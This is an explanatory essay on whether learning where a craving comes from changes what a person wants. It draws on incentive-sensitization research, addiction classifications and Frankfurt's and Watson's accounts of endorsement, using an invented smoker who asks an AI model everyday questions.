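# Addictive Cravings and Engineered Compulsion: When Knowing Where a Craving Comes From Changes What a Person Wants

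## The question: does a craving's origin change what a person wants?

A craving is a felt, recurring pull towards a drug, a product or an activity, often set off by a cue such as the smell of smoke or a phone on the bedside table. Scientists understand some of the causes fairly well. Repeated use of a drug can change the brain so that the pull grows stronger, and a company can build a product that people find hard to put down. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a desire with such a cause should count for less than other desires in judging what a person really wants. The dispute now has practical consequences because people bring everyday requests to AI assistants, and an assistant that knows a good deal about where a craving comes from must decide whether to mention it.

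Ruth, an invented user, is 41 and works evening shifts in a hospital laundry. She has smoked since she was 22. Most nights she watches short videos in bed for longer than she meant to. For about a year she has also talked every day to a companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant. In one week she asks a general-purpose assistant three questions. On Monday she asks which shop near the hospital sells her brand of cigarettes after eleven at night. On Wednesday she asks how to switch off the screen-time limit she set in the spring, which now locks the video app at midnight. On Saturday she asks which paid plan for her companion would lift the cap on daily messages.

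Nothing here is illegal or unusual. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities* cites a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction. The assistant could answer each request in a line or two, and each answer would feed a craving. It could also tell Ruth how she came to have the craving, which she did not ask about.

### Origins and consequences

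Origin information means facts about what caused a desire, as opposed to facts about what satisfying it will bring. Some of the origin information Ruth could receive is about her own brain. Nineteen years of nicotine have caused neuroadaptation, a lasting change in the brain from repeated exposure to a drug or other reward. This is partly why she thinks of a cigarette whenever she passes the loading door.

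Other information about a craving's origin concerns other people's decisions. The video app's makers chose an endless feed and set the next clip to play automatically. Wilkins (2026), in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, lists infinite scrolling, targeted recommendations, notifications and autoplay among the features that companies build in to keep users and earn money from them. Late evening suits such features. *Problematic social media use and academic attainment in physical education undergraduates* describes the time before sleep as one when people have few other demands, the phone is within reach and there is no obvious cue to stop. Whether the makers of Ruth's companion also tuned it to draw out more messages is a factual question about that company.

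Neuroadaptation can happen without anyone designing it, as when someone smokes tobacco they grew in their own garden. Engineered compulsion comes from people's design choices, usually made with a commercial motive, so Ruth can resent a product team in a way that she cannot sensibly resent the receptors in her brain. A craving may also have both causes, since months of using a carefully tuned feed might change the brain too.

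Both kinds of origin information differ from an ordinary warning such as "this will harm your lungs", which corrects a person's belief about a means without changing her ends. An end is something she wants for its own sake, and a means is something she wants because she expects it to get her something else. Suppose Ruth smokes to calm down on a bad shift. Calm is her end and the cigarette is her means. When she learns what smoke does to lungs, she finds out that smoking is worse than she thought for her health, which she already cared about. She may then look for another way to calm down.

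This is the least controversial way for information to change what someone wants, but it often doesn't change what they do. Ruth has known that smoking could damage her lungs for as long as she has smoked. The American Psychiatric Association's *Technology Addictions* lists as a warning sign continued use by people who know it can damage their relationships or health.

Information about a craving's origin does not fit the same pattern. She cannot tell from the fact that nicotine altered her brain alone whether the next cigarette will calm her or what harm it will do. If that fact changes what she wants, it must do so in some other way, and people disagree about whether there is one.

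Learning where a craving comes from tends to teach a person about its consequences too, which complicates the question. If Ruth learns that nicotine withdrawal causes part of her bad mood before a cigarette, she also learns that the mood should ease some weeks after she quits. If she learns that engineers tuned the video feed to lengthen sessions, she has a reason to suspect that something other than enjoyment keeps her there, and she can check whether she feels any better at one o'clock than she did at midnight. In either case, she might change her mind because of the consequences, with the origin serving only as evidence of them. A clean test would reveal the origin to someone who already knew every relevant fact about the consequences, which is easy in a thought experiment but hard with real people.

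### Four things that can change

"What a person wants" is too loose a phrase for the job. Learning where a craving came from could change any of the following:

- the felt craving, meaning how strong the pull is and how often it comes;
- the person's endorsement of it, meaning her approval, on reflection, of being moved by that desire;
- her ends;
- her behaviour, such as how many cigarettes she smokes or whether she leaves the midnight limit in place.

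The idea of endorsement owes much to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires (wanting a cigarette) from second-order desires (wanting, or not wanting, to have that desire). His best-known example is the unwilling addict. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* applies the distinction to phones. It asks whether a person, on reflection, endorses her appetite for a feed, and whether she can keep acting on that judgement, which only her behaviour over time can show.

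If Ruth the smoker read a clear article about nicotine and the brain, she might withdraw her endorsement while the other three stayed the same. Before, she would have called smoking a pleasure that she chose. Now she sees the pull as something the drug did to her, and she would rather it did not move her. At a quarter past nine she passes the loading door, feels the pull as strongly as ever, goes out and smokes. A researcher would find a large effect of the article by giving her a questionnaire about her attitudes, but no effect by counting her cigarettes.

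Instead, only the craving might weaken. She now recognises the restlessness as withdrawal, expects it to pass, and minds it less. She still approves of smoking and still smokes fifteen cigarettes a day at the usual times, because the breaks are part of her shift.

Suppose instead that Ruth doesn't mind smoking but is saving for a trip to see her sister. She learns from the article that cues set off cravings, so she starts leaving the building by another door and gets down to nine cigarettes a day. When she does meet one of the old cues, her craving is as strong as before, and she fully intends to go back to fifteen a day after the trip, so only her behaviour has changed.

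Ends are the hardest of the four to observe. Perhaps Ruth used to value the cigarette after dinner for its own sake, as she did music. After reading the article, she no longer sees it as an end but as a means of relieving discomfort that the previous cigarette caused. She may still crave it and smoke it, and she may still approve of acting on the craving, since relief is worth having on a working night.

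A person can stop endorsing a craving without changing her ends. When Ruth disowns her craving, the most likely explanation is that she always wanted to run her own life and has just learned that nicotine interferes with it. She has applied an old end to a new fact, much as she would with the warning about lungs. A change in her ends would be stranger, since she would have to stop caring about something for its own sake because of how she came to care about it.

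Researchers rarely measure all four. Mader and Marmet (2026), in *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)*, adapted a screening questionnaire for a Swiss national survey. One item asks how often respondents have wanted to stop or restrict an activity because they noticed they were doing too much of it, which is close to a question about endorsement. Another asks how often they have tried to stop or restrict it and failed, which identifies a gap between endorsement and behaviour. Mader and Marmet kept the question about failed attempts in their five-item version because they considered it a marker of the more severe problem. None of the original items asks how strong the pull feels. The item closest to a question about ends, on losing interest in activities the respondent once enjoyed, was left out of the Swiss survey, partly to keep it short.

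Wanting to stop is different from failing to stop, and the difference matters when reading the more alarming surveys. Cosmos Institute cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had actively tried to spend less time on their phones. As the institute points out, most people also say they want to sleep more or drink less, and nobody treats every such shortfall as an addiction. The figure is decent evidence that many students do not fully endorse their phone use, but it doesn't show how many of those who tried to cut back succeeded.

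### Which cravings count as addictions

Clinicians work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization (WHO)'s ICD-11. Ruth's three cravings do not have the same status in these manuals.

| Condition | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use, including nicotine | Yes | Yes |
| Gambling | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming | Internet gaming appears only as a condition for further study | Yes |
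| Social media use | No | No (possibly under a residual category) |
| Chatbot use | No | No |

WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant impairment and would normally have lasted at least twelve months. The definition does not specify a cause, so a player can meet it whether or not the studio tuned the game to keep people playing. A diagnosis therefore does not settle whether the origin of a craving matters.

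Mader and Marmet note that problematic social media use could fall under ICD-11's residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". There is less basis for a chatbot-related diagnosis, and a research review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), treats no such condition as an established disorder. The review uses "problematic use" for maladaptive patterns that go with impairment or distress, "dependence" for psychological reliance with or without loss of control, and "addiction" for a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Vasiliu arranges these in a pyramid with problematic use at the base, which doesn't quite fit the definitions, since a person can be dependent in this sense without clear impairment. Ruth's daily talks with her companion might well amount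 only to dependence.

Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?* reports that researchers disagree about whether the next DSM should classify more behaviours as addictions. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called it far too early for new diagnoses related to chatbots.

In November 2026 an international commission convened by *The Lancet Psychiatry* called on governments to recognise problematic internet use as a public health problem and to regulate features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, objected in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un* (2026). He argues that the internet is an environment where people do countless different things, so "problematic internet use" makes about as much sense as problematic use of the city. He also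 thinks the commission took the addiction model for granted and presented its evidence selectively. The city comparison is a good argument against a single catch-all category, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that particular features make particular apps hard to stop using.

Ordinary usage is much looser than this. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* (McCarroll, Holtz and Meshi, 2021) examined the 23 websites that came up most often in searches on the subject. Only five stated that social media addiction is not an official DSM disorder. Nine explained how clinicians diagnose it, although neither manual has any criteria for doing so. Survey figures can cause the same confusion. Mader and Marmet estimated that 27.7% of regular social media users in Switzerland had problematic use in 2025, compared with 2.5% of regular gamblers, yet of the two only gambling is a recognised addiction.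 They set their cut-off by comparing people's answers with their results on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety. They report that the scale classifies people with limited accuracy, so a score above the cut-off is a reason for closer assessment.

"Addiction" is therefore the right word for what nicotine may have done to Ruth, but a doubtful one for her videos and her companion. When a product's design makes it hard to stop using, "engineered compulsion" is a more exact term, whether the makers aimed at compulsive use or only at more use.

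### Four views

There are four competing views on whether a craving's origin matters. The first is that a craving is a poor guide to what a person values if it is sensitized, meaning that repeated exposure has strengthened the pull of a reward without making it more enjoyable. The second is that what matters is whether the person endorses the craving now, or would endorse it once she had taken in all the relevant facts. The third, familiar from economics, is that a craving is an ordinary preference, to be weighed against her other preferences whatever its history. The fourth is that a craving is discredited if it was created by a product that a company built for compulsive use.

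What the assistant should tell Ruth depends partly on which view is right. It also depends on whether apps and companion chatbots create wants that their users do not value, and whether people who learn about a product's design, or about the brain, change in any of the four ways. Philosophical argument cannot answer these last two questions.

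## First view: a sensitized craving is a poor guide to what a person values

According to the first view, the strength of one class of cravings is a poor measure of what a person gets from satisfying them. This view is based on a theory about what drugs do to the brain. It differs from the common-sense account, in which people want things because they enjoy them, and the more they enjoy something, the more they want it. On that account, the pull Ruth feels as she passes the loading door is a fair measure of what a cigarette gives her.

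### How repeated use strengthens the pull

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers held that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to escape withdrawal. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe cases this doesn't explain. People become addicted to nicotine, though it is not strongly pleasurable, and to cocaine, though it causes only weak withdrawal. Others relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 partly to explain these cases. Their review is the fullest statement of where the theory now stands, but they are also defending their own theory.

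The theory combines two findings. The first is that some effects of a drug grow with repeated use, which researchers call sensitization. Rats given amphetamine every three or four days move about more after each dose than after the last, and Robinson and Berridge (2000) report in *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* that the heightened response can last for months or years after the doses stop. Repeated doses also make the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, release more dopamine in response to the drug. Spaced doses produce sensitization more effectively than continuous exposure.

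The other finding came from Berridge's experiments on taste, which led him and Robinson to think that this dopamine produces "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or its cue. They call this pull incentive salience. It can grow while "liking", the pleasure of the reward when it comes, does not. The leading theory in the 1980s was that dopamine produces pleasure. On that theory sensitization could hardly explain addiction, because people who enjoyed a drug more with each use should need less of it.

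If both findings hold, repeated exposure to a drug leaves a susceptible person's dopamine system over-reactive. Since that system generates "wanting", the drug's pull then grows while the pleasure stays the same or declines slightly. The pull lasts after the drug use stops because the neuroadaptation does.

The system reacts in bursts when a person encounters something that used to accompany the drug or vividly imagines taking it, and stress or excitement makes the bursts stronger. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving in mid-flight, when they can't smoke, and start to feel it as landing approaches.

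Cues can also become attractive in their own right. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) describe the standard test in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*. A lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, then food drops into a dish whatever the rat does. Some rats go to the dish and wait, while others sniff, nibble and bite the lever. Both kinds learn equally well that the lever means food, but only the lever-biters show a surge of dopamine when it appears, and they are also more prone to take drugs and to relapse. Similarly, some smokers would rather puff on a nicotine-free cigarette than receive nicotine through a vein.

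Susceptibility to sensitization varies greatly, partly because of genes, hormones and past stress. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and they suspect that many of those who quit drugs unaided in their thirties never became strongly sensitized. Ruth may therefore be sensitized, but her nineteen years of smoking don't prove it.

### Pulling "wanting" and "liking" apart

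Rats cannot report whether they enjoy sugar, so Berridge studied their facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar movements. He expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the licking, but they had no effect on it. He and his colleagues then used a neurotoxin to destroy 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued anything on their own, and would have starved if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. Yet when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips just as healthy rats do. They could also still learn, and gaped at the sweet taste after the experimenters paired it with nausea. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine produces the motivational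 pull of a reward, not the pleasure or the learning.

Cindy Wyvell, working with Berridge, ran the opposite test by raising dopamine. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, a chapter by Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton (2014), describes the experiment. On some days rats learned to press a lever for sugar, and on other days they heard a noise whenever free sugar arrived. Wyvell then put tiny drops of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into some of the rats' brains. Those rats showed no more pleasure in sugar than the others, and in silence they pressed the lever no more often. When the noise sounded, all the rats pressed more, but the amphetamine rats pressed over four times as often as before and more than 50 per cent more often than the others. The extra pressing stopped when the noise did.

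In a second experiment, Wyvell gave rats a course of amphetamine and then kept them off it for ten days. The noise still triggered twice as much pressing as in rats with no drug history. This is the closest laboratory model of a former user who meets an old cue. The rats no longer had the drug in their bodies, so the most likely cause is a lasting change in the brain.

The salt-cue experiment separates a cue's pull from what the animal has learned about it. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe how their laboratory trained rats to associate one tone with a squirt of salt solution three times as salty as the sea, which rats dislike, and another with a pleasant sugar solution. A third tone was paired with no taste. Electrodes recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which "wanting" signals pass, and these fired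 strongly only at the sugar tone. Overnight, injections depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, a condition they had never experienced. The experimenters then played the tones without the tastes. The salt tone now set off at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even though the rats had not tasted salt since their need for it arose.

The reversal also shows in behaviour. Sodium-depleted rats will readily drink a bitter or sour liquid that once came mixed with salt. Heck and colleagues cite the same effect from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge.

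The salt experiment is evidence against the idea that a cue's pull is simply a stored record of past pleasure, since the cue strongly attracted the rats even though their past experience with it was bad. The experiment shows less than people sometimes take from it. It does not separate "wanting" from "liking", because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, sodium-starved rats also enjoy salt more. It also shows little about dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a later rat study, found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the appetite for salt unchanged.

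Another possible explanation is that the rat in effect works out that it needs salt and that the tone used to signal salt. Zhang and colleagues accept that a brain system able to plan far enough ahead could revalue the tone in this way. They reply that a plan should last, whereas a cue's effects fade almost as soon as the cue does.

The clearest cases in people come from very low doses. Robinson and Berridge, in the 2024 review, describe a study in which cocaine users chose between two buttons, one for salt water and one for a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues had five volunteers with histories of heroin use press a lever for injections of morphine.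 They pressed it for a low dose that they described as a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

These studies show that a drug can drive behaviour without any pleasure the user can report, but they involve a handful of people, who felt no craving either. Ruth does feel her cravings, so it matters more for her case that felt wanting and felt pleasure can change separately. Robinson and Berridge's 2000 paper cites an experiment in which the drug pergolide lowered cocaine users' ratings of their high and raised their agreement with "I want cocaine", while they took as much cocaine as before. A ten-year study of drinkers, cited in the 2024 review, found that those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more as the years passed, while their liking for it stayed the same.

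### The kappa model

Zhang and colleagues put the idea into an equation. They start from the ordinary account of learning in computer science, on which the learned value V of a cue is the reward it announces, r, plus the discounted value of whatever comes after it:

V(now) = r + γ × V(next)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Someone who learns only by this rule must meet the reward again before the value of its cue can change. To allow for sudden changes, Zhang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the present state of the body and brain:

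Pull(now) = κ × r + γ × V(next)

When κ is 1, pull equals learned value. Satiety lowers κ below 1, and hunger or sensitization raises it above 1. None of these changes the learned values.

Suppose Ruth starts her evening break at her locker, then walks to the loading door, where she lights a cigarette. The cigarette has a reward of 10, and γ is 0.8. The door comes immediately before the cigarette, so its learned value is 10. The locker comes one step earlier and has no reward of its own, so its learned value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Sensitization then raises κ from 1 to 3.

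| Cue | Learned value | Pull when κ = 1 | Pull when κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locker | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Loading door | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The pull Ruth feels at the door has tripled, but she has learned nothing new about cigarettes. If someone asked her at the locker how good the next one would be, she would give the same answer as before. Sensitization has strengthened the pull of the cue nearest the reward. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in rats that heard two tones in sequence before getting sugar. Ventral pallidum neurons normally responded most to the first tone, which carries the most information. In rats that had received a course of amphetamine a month earlier, or that had amphetamine in their blood during the test, the response shifted towards the second tone. The shift appeared the first time the rats heard that tone in the new state. The response to the sugar itself did not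 change.

Multiplying by κ cannot turn a repellent cue into an attractive one, so for the salt experiment Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of κ. If the salt tone has a learned value of −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the pull becomes −1.3 + ln 5, or about +0.3. Adding also keeps rewards in order. If three foods worth 3, 2 and 1 all turn bad, multiplying by −1 makes the old favourite the worst, while subtracting 4 leaves it the least bad, which is closer to what happens.

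In the model, a pull of 30 could come from a reward of 30 with κ at 1 or a reward of 10 with κ at 3. An onlooker who observes only the pull cannot tell which, and neither can Ruth if she goes by the pull alone. But nobody can yet measure κ directly in a person. It differs from one appetite to another, and researchers infer it from the same shifts in behaviour that they want it to explain. Zhang and colleagues call their model an incremental step and list the question of what an animal will "want" most among the problems still open.

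### From a strong pull to a doubtful value

Holton and Berridge extend the argument from wanting to value by distinguishing desires that depend on beliefs about what is good from desires that are insulated from those beliefs. Suppose someone wants to visit St Petersburg, then decides that it is too Western to be worth the trip and that Moscow would be better. The desire to see St Petersburg fades because it depended on a belief about what was worth seeing. Cravings are desires of the second kind. A person can think the next dose will be unpleasant, harmful and pointless, and still crave it. Holton and Berridge also call cravings intrinsic, meaning that they are for the drug itself and not for the drug as a means to pleasure.

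They explain why an animal might have desires like this. A creature that eats many foods could form beliefs about which ones are good for it and then want those. Or it could skip the beliefs and let each experience adjust its desire for that food directly, which is simpler. It would need only a running average:

new average = old average + (latest sample − old average) ÷ number of samples

If four strawberries have averaged 6 and the fifth is worth 11, the correction is (11 − 6) ÷ 5 = 1, and the desire rises to 7. According to Holton and Berridge, dopamine carries this correction, and the brain credits it to whatever the creature is consuming at the time. A drug that raises dopamine directly can trigger the same correction without delivering anything worth 11, and the desire still rises to 7. They therefore regard the resulting craving as an irrational intrinsic desire. They object to it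 because a normally reliable system has malfunctioned, so their objection does not apply to every desire with a cause in the brain.

They use relapse to argue against treating addiction as ordinary choice. People who have come through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who have never used it, and they usually do so after encountering a cue. If addicts simply weighed the pros and cons, these people should be the least likely to start again, because they have already been through the hardship of stopping and know better than anyone what addiction is like.

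The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder reach a related conclusion. In their theory, to desire something for its own sake is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward. Addiction poses a problem for this theory, as a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. With ordinary food, the learning signal dies down once the food is as good as expected, and the desire settles. A drug stimulates the signal artificially, so the desire can keep growing. If the state of the reward system fixes what a person desires, a man who sells his daughter's bicycle to buy cocaine seems to care more about cocaine than about her. Arpaly and Schroeder also hold that praise and blame depend on what people desire, so their theory could imply that he deserves more blame than most of us would give him. They answer that the drug corrupts the learning signal,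 which then builds up far more motivation than his desire accounts for, so his craving makes him seem to desire the drug more than he does.

Holton and Berridge hold that the man really does want cocaine as much as his behaviour suggests, but that the want is defective, while Arpaly and Schroeder hold that he wants it less than his behaviour suggests. On either account, how hard he pursues cocaine is a poor guide to what matters to him.

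Knowing where a craving comes from therefore helps show what a person values, but only in a limited way. A strong craving is evidence that she values something only to the extent that the craving would be weaker if she didn't. Sensitization makes the craving strong whether or not she values the thing, so its strength becomes weak evidence that she does, but not evidence that she doesn't. The drinkers in the ten-year study, for example, continued to enjoy alcohol even as their wanting outgrew their enjoyment.

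Measuring pleasure wouldn't settle the matter either, because people value plenty of things they don't enjoy, such as sitting up with a sick parent. The first view only rules out Ruth's inference that she must love smoking because she wants a cigarette so badly. She would need other evidence, perhaps how she feels when she has finished one, or whether she misses smoking on a day when nothing reminds her of it.

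On the same theory, knowing this probably won't quieten her craving much. If cravings are insulated from beliefs about what is good, they should also be insulated from the belief that they are misleading. The first view therefore gives her a reason to withdraw her endorsement of the craving, but predicts that the felt pull will mostly remain. Holton and Berridge allow that beliefs can still affect behaviour through self-control. Addicts who see a clear and immediate reason to hold back often manage it, as airline pilots do when they would lose their jobs over a single failed drug test.

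### How strong is the evidence in people?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from rats, and some researchers doubt that sensitization happens in people, as Robinson and Berridge acknowledge in the 2024 review. They cite reviewers who find overwhelming evidence that stimulant drugs sensitize behaviour in humans and other primates, and compelling evidence that dopamine release sensitizes too. They also point to brain scans in which drug cues set off unusually strong responses in people with addictions. Such scans fit the theory, but a scan of someone already addicted cannot show whether the response grew with use or was strong from the start.

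Some brain scans seem to conflict with the sensitization theory. Some researchers argue that addicted people have too little dopamine activity, citing studies that found fewer dopamine receptors of one type (D2) in their brains. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use might cause the loss, and that some studies do not find it. They add that people don't normally take drugs in a hospital scanner, and that this setting could suppress a sensitized response. Some evidence supports this last point, since cocaine users who prepare the drug with their own equipment show the sensitized response more readily. The point is also convenient for Robinson and Berridge, because they can use it to explain away many negative results.

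Researchers disagree about whether incentive-sensitization theory explains opioid addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it does in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, while acknowledging the disagreement. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* reviews evidence that setting affects heroin and cocaine in opposite ways, in both rats and people, and concludes that no model with a single mechanism for all drugs can explain this. The case for applying the theory is stronger for smokers than for heroin users, since nicotine raises dopamine and sensitizes animals in the usual way.

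### Rival explanations

Someone who accepts that sensitization occurs may still doubt that it is the main cause of addiction. The rival explanations matter because each implies something different about how far a person should trust a strong craving.

| Explanation | What keeps the person using | What a strong craving is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitization | Amplified pull of the drug and its cues | Little about value |
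| Withdrawal | Relief from discomfort | A dose would bring relief now |
| Distorted learning | Inflated expectation of pleasure | An expectation she can check against the next dose |
| Habit | Automatic response to a situation | Little, and there may be no craving at all |
| Impaired control | Weakened restraint | As much as any other desire |
| Choice in low mood | The drug's worth to someone who feels bad | The drug is worth something to her in that mood |

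Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to escape withdrawal. They deny that withdrawal is the main problem, because if it were, people who had got through it would be safe from relapse. Some studies of cocaine users find only modest symptoms after stopping, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. They also argue against explaining addiction as habit, because automatic actions take over when attention wanders. They retell the story of a man who told a caller that eating an apple was a good way to avoid smoking, and learned from the caller that he was smoking as he spoke. This describes some of Ruth's cigarettes well, but it does not fit someone who spends the day finding money, a dealer and a deal, which takes attention and ingenuity. They treat impaired control as a complement to their own theory, since a strong urge does more damage when restraint is weak.

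The distorted-learning account is the closest rival to the sensitization account, and it matters most for whether knowing where a craving comes from can change it. Its defenders hold that dopamine signals the gap between expected and actual reward, so that a drug leaves a false memory of how good it was. If so, craving is a kind of mistake that the right information might correct. Holton and Berridge object that Wyvell's rats pressed harder only while the noise played, and that a belief about how good sugar is would hardly come and go with a noise. Heck and colleagues describe attempts to combine the two accounts, in which the gap signal itself gives cues their pull.

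*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* offers a bigger challenge. It compares experiments on animals and humans and concludes that people with addictions choose drugs mainly for what the drugs do for them, especially when they feel bad, and that habit and compulsion matter less. Suppose Ruth smokes the most on the shifts that upset her most. On this account, her craving then is fairly good evidence that a cigarette does something for her, even if she would do better to find another comfort. The first view is strongest for cravings that cues set off in someone who feels fine and expects no great pleasure, and much weaker for cravings that rise with the person's distress.

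### Cravings without a drug

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs, but two of Ruth's three cravings don't involve drugs. In the 2024 review they extend it to some behavioural addictions. Gambling cues set off unusually strong brain responses in compulsive gamblers, as food cues do in some binge eaters. Some Parkinson's patients also develop new compulsions when they take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge now think people especially prone to sensitization may develop it through the activity alone.

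Uncertainty is one way this might happen. Rats find a cue that brings food half the time more attractive than one that always does, and a history of uncertain rewards makes them respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as a history of drug use would. Heck and colleagues suggest that animals benefit from paying close attention to a cue whose meaning is still uncertain, and that casinos exploit this tendency in gamblers. A feed in which the next clip may or may not be funny is similarly uncertain, but experiments on rats can't show that short videos sensitize people. Researchers have only begun to look for the split between wanting and liking in chatbot users, including in a month-long trial.

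Holton and Berridge distinguish drug cravings from other cravings in a way that weakens the first view outside drugs. An app does not act on dopamine chemically, so the desire for it must have begun with something the user enjoyed or otherwise benefited from, and the system that forms desires was working normally. The desire can still outlive the enjoyment, because well-established cravings fade very slowly, and a person who acts on one against her better judgement is still being irrational in a familiar way. For Ruth's videos, then, the first view gives a reason to ask whether she still enjoys them as much as she used to, whereas for nicotine it gives a reason to doubt that the craving ever reflected her enjoyment.

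Ruth's craving for her companion may not fit the theory. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that cravings are not irresistible and that they can be cue-induced, goal-focused or attachment-based. Sensitization is a theory of cue-induced cravings, so it may apply if a phone notification makes Ruth crave her evening conversation. But if she craves it because she has become attached to the companion, the strength of her craving may be good evidence of how much she cares about it.

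## Second view: the person's own endorsement decides, now or after full information

Ruth may crave her companion out of attachment or because her phone buzzed. Either way, she can ask herself whether she wants this desire to move her to act. On the second view, how much the craving counts depends on her answer. Defenders of this view disagree about whether to use the answer she gives now or the one she would give if she had all the facts.

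### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt set out the simplest version of this view in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside a criticism of his own. Frankfurt's account requires more than second-order desires, or desires about desires, because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug so that he knows how it feels, but who may take care that he can never satisfy the craving. A second-order volition is the desire for a particular first-order desire to lead to action. Such volitions come close to endorsement, and Frankfurt thinks nobody counts as a person without them.

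He then imagines three addicts with the same physical condition and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to restore it. The wanton addict takes no side. He may have conflicting desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants the craving to move him.

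Greenspan, a philosopher who applied Frankfurt's account to her own years as a smoker, points out that an adult can be a wanton about a single matter. So Ruth could resemble all three addicts in one week. She calls smoking a pleasure. She set the midnight limit on the video app because she didn't want the feed to keep her awake, but by Wednesday she wants the limit gone. She has never asked herself whether she wants to want her daily talks with the companion.

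Ruth already disowned the craving in the spring, so if she learns how the video app's makers designed the feed, she has little endorsement left to withdraw. She may still blame herself less, or look for a better safeguard than a limit she can switch off, and both would be worth having.

Her smoking is different because she endorses it, and learning what nicotine did to her brain could change that. Whether it does depends on why she approves. If she approves because she likes the breaks and the company at the loading door, she will still have both after she learns about the nicotine. But if she approves because she thinks the desire expresses her own taste, the news removes her reason. Frankfurt's willing addict would learn nothing new, since he already knows that he is addicted and likes it.

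In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks both of them may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Each is fully responsible for turning it on, but neither is solely responsible. If a company had engineered one of Ruth's cravings and she were entirely happy with it, Frankfurt could hold the company responsible without thinking the craving any less hers.

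The wanton addict can use information about consequences. If he hears that the price will drop on Tuesday, he will wait. But learning that the drug altered his brain doesn't help him plan. It could change him only if it made him see the craving as something to approve or reject, and then he would no longer be a wanton about it. If a company tuned Ruth's companion to draw out messages, learning this might affect her in the same way. She would ask for the first time whether she approves of those evening conversations, and she might well decide that she does.

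Frankfurt sets no standard for how carefully she must decide. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. It is hard to see why a decision made that way should settle anything.

### Why should a desire about a desire have authority?

Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. Suppose Ruth wants a cigarette and also wants that desire not to move her. These desires compete, and Frankfurt has to explain why the second is more her own than the first. She might not care which of them wins, in which case she is a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would not help, since the same question arises about it.

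Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson replied that a decision to ask no more questions is arbitrary. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, similarly objects that Frankfurt never explains what makes the higher-order verdict rightfully binding.

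Watson's own account starts from the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, yet place no value at all on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a calm and honest moment, she would put forward as making for a good and defensible life. When people deliberate, they mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. Ruth asks whether it is worth going out in the rain for a cigarette. If she judges that it isn't, she will also want the craving not to move her.

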